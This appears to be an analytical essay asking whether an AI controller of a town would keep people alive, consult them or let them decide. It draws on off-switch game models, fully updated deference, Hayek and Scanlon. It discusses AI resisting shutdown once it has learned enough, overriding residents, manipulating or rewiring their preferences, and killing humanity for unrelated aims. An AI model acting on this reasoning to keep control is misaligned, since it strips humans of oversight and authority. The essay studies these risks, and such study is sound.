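People could lose their lives, their chance to be asked, or their authority to decide. A resident could live for decades under a controller that never asks her opinion, or answer its questions every week without changing anything it does. Premises 1 to 3 would be enough to give the controller reason to keep some people alive and answering questions, but all six are needed to give it reason to preserve the whole town's authority to decide.

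The premise that people keep changing needs less defence than the others, because even a long run of successful checks can't show that opinions have stopped changing.

### Aims that have nothing to do with people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect that a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, doubt that its aims would depend on people. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that values symmetry. They argue that it would not need to keep us, even though human bodies are fairly symmetrical and people make a lot of car wheels. It could arrange the same atoms more symmetrically and build factories that make wheels without people. Even if its taste required human beings, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using few resources.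 Farmers who wanted eggs treated hens in much the same way, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that hens get better conditions only when somebody cares about them.

People are the best source of evidence about themselves, but the controller needs evidence about the town's residents only while it has decisions to make about the town. Similarly, a shepherd needs an accurate count of his sheep as long as he keeps them, but needing the count gives him no reason to keep sheep. If the controller didn't care about the residents and had no other use for them, it could get rid of them and would then have no need for polls, so the need to stay calibrated wouldn't keep them alive.

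### Whether the evidence has to come from living people

In his forum post *AI Needs Us?*, Tom Dekan tries to get around this by starting with an AI that wants knowledge for its own sake. He argues that some data has no description shorter than itself, and that a human life may be like this. He adds that some complex systems can't be predicted without letting them run. Even on a billiard table, predicting the ninth collision means allowing for the gravity of a person standing nearby. He concludes that a superintelligent AI would keep people around to observe them.

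But data that can't be compressed isn't necessarily worth having. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no much shorter description, yet nobody would preserve a coin to get more such data. One commenter objected that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to compute them, so by Dekan's reasoning the AI should turn everything, including people, into computers. Dekan replied that it would prefer more complex subjects. By his measure, the digits of pi are simple because a short program can generate them all. The response was that an AI could create new things specifically to be interesting, and that these would be more interesting than anything that already existed.

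Useful predictions are also possible when the details are unpredictable. The weather is chaotic, but forecasters can predict it well enough with measurements from scattered stations, and a controller that sets bus timetables doesn't need to predict every resident's next thought. Dekan accepts that approximations work for routine tasks, but worries that a model would miss rare events, such as a small invention or a cultural shift. That is a good reason to keep measuring, although it doesn't show that everyone has to be measured.

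An AI that wanted people only as a subject of study might also not need them alive. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it could store records of human brains and occasionally run copies of them. Dekan notes in his post, following the novelist Iain M. Banks, that accurate enough simulations of people might be conscious, in which case switching them off would kill them. This would trouble an AI with moral concerns, but such an AI would already have a reason not to harm the original people.

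Another commenter on Dekan's post granted that an AI would need some real people to calibrate its simulations, but argued that it could do without them once it had succeeded. A later reply was that even a working simulation has to be checked against the people it simulates. Because people change, the AI would have to repeat that check regularly. The same reply included a possible way to do this, in which real people would live on a real planet under a false sky. They would make decisions all day but have no power over the AI watching them.

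Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar, who study marketing and technology at King's College London, predict in Scientific American's *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity* that AI will eventually take over every job, and that the last to go will be "human feedback provider". People in this job would supply this evidence by telling AI what they want and taking part in experiments, so that it could work out even how much salt to put in each mouthful of food. The job would end when a computer understood people completely.

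Tuncdogan and Acar compare these workers to Garry Kasparov, whom Deep Blue's developers needed to test the chess computer's ability. Developers of chess programs no longer need a human champion for that. But people's preferences change, unlike the rules of chess, so even a complete understanding of what people want could be out of date within a year. The feedback job might therefore last longer than Tuncdogan and Acar expect, but it still wouldn't give the workers authority over decisions.

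Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who worked on human oversight of AI at Google DeepMind, give a reason why people might always be necessary. In a discussion of their work, Sophie Bridgers wrote that humans are "definitionally the source of information about human values". Something is a human value only if people hold it, and an AI's decision that nobody would endorse even under the best conditions isn't in line with human values. She imagines people answering and debating a series of questions, and an AI using their responses to draft a constitution for itself. The people then review the draft, and their objections reveal values the AI missed.

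Charlie Steiner replied that a committee of people is a physical system. An AI good enough at predicting physical systems could therefore predict what the committee would say about its proposal and, if the prediction was accurate, use it as the feedback without the committee having to meet.

Bridgers's definition explains what makes a claim about human values true, not how anyone finds out. Only rain in Paris can make it true that it is raining there, but someone in London can know about it from a forecast. She can trust the forecast because of the forecasters' record, and the controller would need some real meetings to build a record of its own. If an audit of 300 randomly chosen meetings found no errors, the controller might then hold a real meeting for only one decision in a hundred.

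Steiner also argued that a real committee is more exposed to manipulation than a predicted one. This is a fair point if the controller wants a particular verdict. But residents can attend a real meeting and see what the committee decides, whereas they would have to take the controller's word for what a predicted committee would have decided.

### Asking people and obeying them

Living people probably have to supply some of the evidence, at least while the controller's aims involve them. Whether they also need authority is a separate question. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) addresses it with a simple model in which an AI can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the AI is unsure whether the action would be good for the person, and she knows, letting her decide prevents the action if it's bad and allows it if it's good. The AI's uncertainty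 therefore gives it a reason to accept correction, though a weaker one if the person makes mistakes.

Suppose a Sunday bus would be worth $1,000 a week to the town if residents want it and would waste $1,000 a week if they don't. A residents' meeting judges correctly 95% of the time. If the controller's confidence that residents want the bus is p, its expected weekly gains are:

act without asking = $1,000 × (2p − 1)

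let the meeting decide = $1,000 × (p − 0.05)

The controller could also ask for the meeting's opinion and then make its own decision:

| Controller's confidence | Act without asking | Let the meeting decide | Ask, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $200 | $550 | $550 |
| 90% | $800 | $850 | $850 |
| 99% | $980 | $940 | $980 |

Letting the meeting decide is better than acting alone when the controller is less than 95% confident, because the meeting is then more likely to be right. But asking the meeting and then deciding is never worse than either, so the need for information gives the controller a reason to ask the meeting but not to obey it. A controller that is 60% sure will follow the meeting's advice anyway. If the controller is 99% sure, a "no" from the meeting would lower its confidence only to 84%, and it would still run the bus.

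*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reworks the problem as a signalling game, in which the person knows her own preferences, the AI doesn't, and she sends it messages about them. If she is fully rational, the AI is always willing to let her decide. The formulas for the Sunday bus give the same result. If the meeting never made mistakes, the controller would do better to let it decide than to act alone whenever the controller was less than 100% confident. But residents do make mistakes, and even if they didn't, the controller would gain just as much from the meeting's advice as from its orders.

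People may take less care over advice than over a decision that binds the town, just as they overstate what they would pay when no money changes hands. Suppose the meeting is wrong 15% of the time when it only advises. A controller that is 90% confident would then run the bus whatever the meeting said, so it would gain nothing by asking. It would expect to gain $800 by keeping the decision and $850 by giving the meeting the final word. This is an instrumental reason to give the meeting authority, and the most direct one available. Its force may be limited, though, because the controller could get some of the same benefit by promising to obey the meeting on one issue in ten, chosen at random after the vote.

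The calculations also assume that the controller's confidence is justified. Suppose it is 99% sure about every service it proposes but right about only 80% of them. If it consults the meetings but makes the final decision itself, it will override every objection and gain an average of $600 per service. If the meetings had the final word, the average would be $750. The controller can't recognize this advantage because, by its own figures, it does better to keep control. If it learned that it was overconfident, it would lower its confidence and go on deciding. The engineers therefore have a reason to make the meetings binding that the controller doesn't share, since they can see that the meetings would do better.

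### When the controller has learned enough

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the person at the switch is the AI's only source of information about its objective. A real controller has other ways to learn, so it could also refuse to be switched off, finish learning what people want, and then act on that. This is called the problem of fully updated deference.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. While the AI doesn't know the colour, people can argue that it should let them switch it off, since they would go on to make plenty of things in the right colour. But once the AI asks them and they say red, it no longer has any reason to listen to them.

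The same post reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley developed the approach that the example criticises. Russell argued that an AI with suitably broad starting assumptions would learn gradually, act cautiously and ask permission. He said it could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the start. He added that if its final estimate of human preferences was 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit.

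Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects its picture of human values to be far from the truth by then. The AI could also foresee reaching this point and start resisting shutdown well before it does. The post concludes that they disagree mainly about whether the AI could form a wrong picture that it can't correct.

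Drift answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. If people's favourite colour keeps changing, the AI can't finish learning it and has to go on asking. But the answers affect only the colour of the paperclips it makes. The town's controller could likewise interview 14 residents a month forever, adjust the buses to suit them, and never let anyone switch it off.

Human authority therefore needs a basis other than the controller's ignorance. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a deferential AI as one that leaves certain decisions to people, possibly even when it believes that it understands better what is right or what they will later prefer. An AI that learns more has no less reason to defer in this sense, but its designers have to build the deference in and decide whom the AI should obey. For example, if an AI that ran a city's electricity grid let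 any one person shut it down, many people could suffer or die.

### How many people need to be free

Hayek bases his case for liberty on our ignorance, and it supports much more than asking people questions. In *The Case for Freedom* (Foundation for Economic Education, 1960), he wrote that if we knew all our future wants, "there would be little case for liberty". We don't know them, and we rarely know who will discover something that others turn out to want. So it matters more that somebody is free to try any given thing than that everyone can do the same things. A freedom that only one person in a million uses may do more good than one that everybody uses.

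Polling is poorly suited to this kind of discovery. In a country of 500 million, a freedom that one person in a million would use has about 500 potential users. A poll of 1,067 people has about a 0.1% chance of including even one of them. If 5 million randomly chosen people had this freedom, they would include about five potential users on average and almost certainly at least one.

By this reasoning, a controller that wanted discoveries would need far more free people than a pollster needs respondents, but perhaps still only 1% of the population. That would be too few if only one person in the country could make a particular discovery, because there would be a 99% chance that this person was not free. Hayek argued that freedom has to go to everyone because nobody can identify such people in advance. But he also thought it better for some to be free than none, and observed that unfree majorities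 have benefited from free minorities. A controller could cite him to support keeping a few neighbourhoods free.

Hayek's argument has a further problem as advice to a controller. He noted that liberty makes complete foresight impossible, so people's freedom is a cause of the controller's ignorance as well as a way to reduce it. A controller that wants only accurate predictions can get them by allowing people to do less, which is another form of the incentive to make people predictable. Hayek thought that if people tried only what accepted knowledge recommended, they might learn to predict the results of everything they did, and civilisation could come to a standstill because nothing would prompt new discoveries. This would be a serious loss to a controller that depended on human discoveries, but it might be a good result for one that cared only about its forecasts or could invent things without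 human help.

Freedom also has a drawback for the controller, because residents will sometimes decide differently than it would have. With the costs assumed earlier, errors and interviews about late buses cost the town about $4,900 a year. Self-government could save at most that much on this question, even if it provided perfect evidence for free. A controller that expected residents' own mistakes about the buses to cost $10,000 a year would therefore keep the decision for itself. On this calculation, it would have reason to let the whole town decide only if self-government brought larger benefits, such as Hayek's discoveries or better-formed preferences.

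### One voter

In Isaac Asimov's short story "Franchise" (1955), set in 2008, the United States no longer holds elections. Instead, a computer called Multivac consults a single citizen, Norman Muller of Bloomington, Indiana. It asks him a series of questions and combines his answers with other data to work out how the country would have voted. Muller worries that people will blame him if the result is bad. Afterwards he is proud that Americans have exercised their right to vote through him, although he never chose a candidate and nobody else voted either.

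Suppose Multivac always picks the person who would have won an election. It is then perfectly calibrated, but the citizens have no way of knowing that. Rival parties can watch a vote count and demand a recount, but the only direct way to test Multivac is to hold the election it replaced.

The country could hold a real election in, say, one year in ten, chosen at random after Multivac had announced its result. That would restore the check, but the two results might differ. If the officials then improved Multivac but still put its candidate in office, the election would have served only as a very large survey. The voters would have authority only if the candidate they chose took office.

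Citizens in the story also have no way to vote against Multivac. If they came to dislike the arrangement, they would depend on the machine to report it. A faulty Multivac might report that the public was content with it, and Muller's answers could not overrule that report because Multivac treats them as evidence, not instructions. If people form some of their preferences by choosing, Multivac would also gradually have fewer preferences to measure.

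### Reasons that don't depend on ignorance

Econlib (2017), an economics website, argues that Hayek overstated his point about omniscience. Even if everyone knew all their future wants, people without freedom would be subject to government force, and a government that knows what people want may not intend to give it to them. Better knowledge could make such a government worse. If a controller knew that residents would go on strike over a 30% fare increase but not over a 29% one, it could safely charge them 29% more.

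Econlib's argument gives residents a good reason to want authority, but it gives the controller no reason to grant it. The town would therefore have to act on the argument before handing over its services. Hayek's argument can also appeal to rulers, because they too may benefit from what free people discover.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains what people might still value about choosing when someone else could choose well for them. Scanlon, in *The Significance of Choice*, distinguishes three kinds of value:

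- Predictive value: a diner's choice from the menu is usually a good guide to what he will enjoy.
- Demonstrative value: a man wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she could pick one she would like more, because his choice reflects his feelings and the thought he has given it.
- Symbolic value: where people normally decide for themselves, taking a decision away from someone implies that he is not competent to make it.

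The predictive value of choosing for oneself depends on the alternatives. In a restaurant with unfamiliar food, Scanlon might get a better meal by letting his more sophisticated friends order, though he might still order for himself to avoid revealing his ignorance. An accurate model can do what the friends do, so it reduces the predictive value of choosing, but it doesn't replace the other kinds of value. If a controller correctly predicted which present the husband would choose and had it delivered, it would spoil much of the point of giving one.

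A controller that aims to give people what they want can have a reason to leave decisions to them, because people want to make some decisions themselves. Suppose a resident choosing a flat would make a mistake 5% of the time, the controller would make one 2% of the time, and a mistake would cost her $1,000. The controller would save her $30 on average by choosing for her, but if making the choice herself is worth more than that to her, it should leave the choice to her. This reason comes from knowing what she wants, so unlike the need for evidence about her preferences, it doesn't weaken as the controller's model improves. It could disappear if she stopped caring about choosing for herself, which might happen after many years of having others choose for her.

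People differ in how much they value particular choices. Scanlon observes that some drivers resent even a brief buzzer reminding them to wear a seat belt, while he considers the loss trivial. He thinks that laws restricting people for their own good are likely to seem justified when:

- the choice could lead to a very serious loss;
- people's own choices are a poor protection against it;
- little demonstrative value is at stake;
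- the mistake is so common that the law doesn't treat any group as inferior.

A controller could plausibly defend compulsory seat belts on these grounds, but not a decision about whom a resident should marry.

The philosopher Enoch makes a similar distinction about autonomy in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, between nonalienation (roughly, living in line with one's deepest commitments) and sovereignty (having the final say). A controller with an excellent model could arrange a resident's life to fit her commitments perfectly, but she would have no sovereignty unless she could refuse. *Sovereignty, authenticity and the patient preference predictor* describes a person's sovereign domain as the decisions that are properly hers to control. Her medical treatment is an obvious candidate, but the bus timetable isn't hers alone, so if anyone is sovereign over it, the town is.

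The debate about predicting patients' wishes is partly about this distinction. Funer and Hempeler, in *From Inferring Preferences to Enabling Choice*, argue that following what a patient has deliberately said or written respects her autonomy better than following even a highly accurate prediction. They want AI to help more people record their wishes in advance. Earp and colleagues defend prediction, but for patients who can no longer decide. A controller that overruled residents who were able to decide would need a different defence.

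### What different controllers would need

How much a controller needs from people therefore depends on what it is trying to do:

| Controller's aim | Evidence it needs from people | Reason to let them decide |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy people's current wishes | A sample for shared services, and each person for decisions about their own life | Wherever people want to decide |
| Follow people's changing values | Repeated samples, including people it hasn't influenced | Wide free choice, if values develop through choosing |
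| Forecast resistance | A small sample, or none once people can't resist | None, except as a concession |
| Gain knowledge | Perhaps a few people to observe, or only records | Only where free choice is what it wants to study |
| Something that doesn't involve people | None | None |

The aim of satisfying people's current wishes protects them less than it seems to, because a controller could meet it by changing the wishes. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) mentions the possibility that a machine built to satisfy preferences would modify people's brains to make their desires as easy as possible to satisfy. A controller that counted only the share of wishes it satisfied might also prefer a town with fewer residents. Its designers would have to rule out both outcomes.

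A controller that follows people's changing values has the best instrumental reason to leave decisions with many people. If people develop their values partly by making decisions, taking over those decisions would leave the controller with less change to follow. The controller also needs some self-governing communities as a holdout group, to compare with those it influences. This reason to leave decisions with people could apply to most of the population, or only to enough towns for a reliable comparison. It also depends on which changes in values the designers count, because a controller that followed any change could follow the ones it had caused.

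A controller needs to know much less to forecast resistance. If it asked 30 randomly chosen residents whether they would join a strike, and none said yes, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the town would join. This assumes that residents answer honestly, and people who plan to resist have good reason not to. The controller might therefore let people complain freely to learn what angers them, without giving them any power. Careful polling is thus poor evidence that a controller means well. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* notes that even a permanently misaligned AI would try to learn what people want, because the information is useful to it.

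A controller that wants knowledge might value free people as a research subject, since it can't observe what free people do if there are none. But one town of them might be enough, and humanity would compete for the controller's attention with everything else it could study or create.

A controller whose aims don't involve people would still have to predict their resistance for as long as they could switch it off. During that time it might run the same monthly polls as a controller that wanted to serve them, and the buses might be just as good. The town would learn more about which kind of controller it had from a binding vote that went against the controller's forecast, although an indifferent controller might obey that vote too if people could still switch it off.
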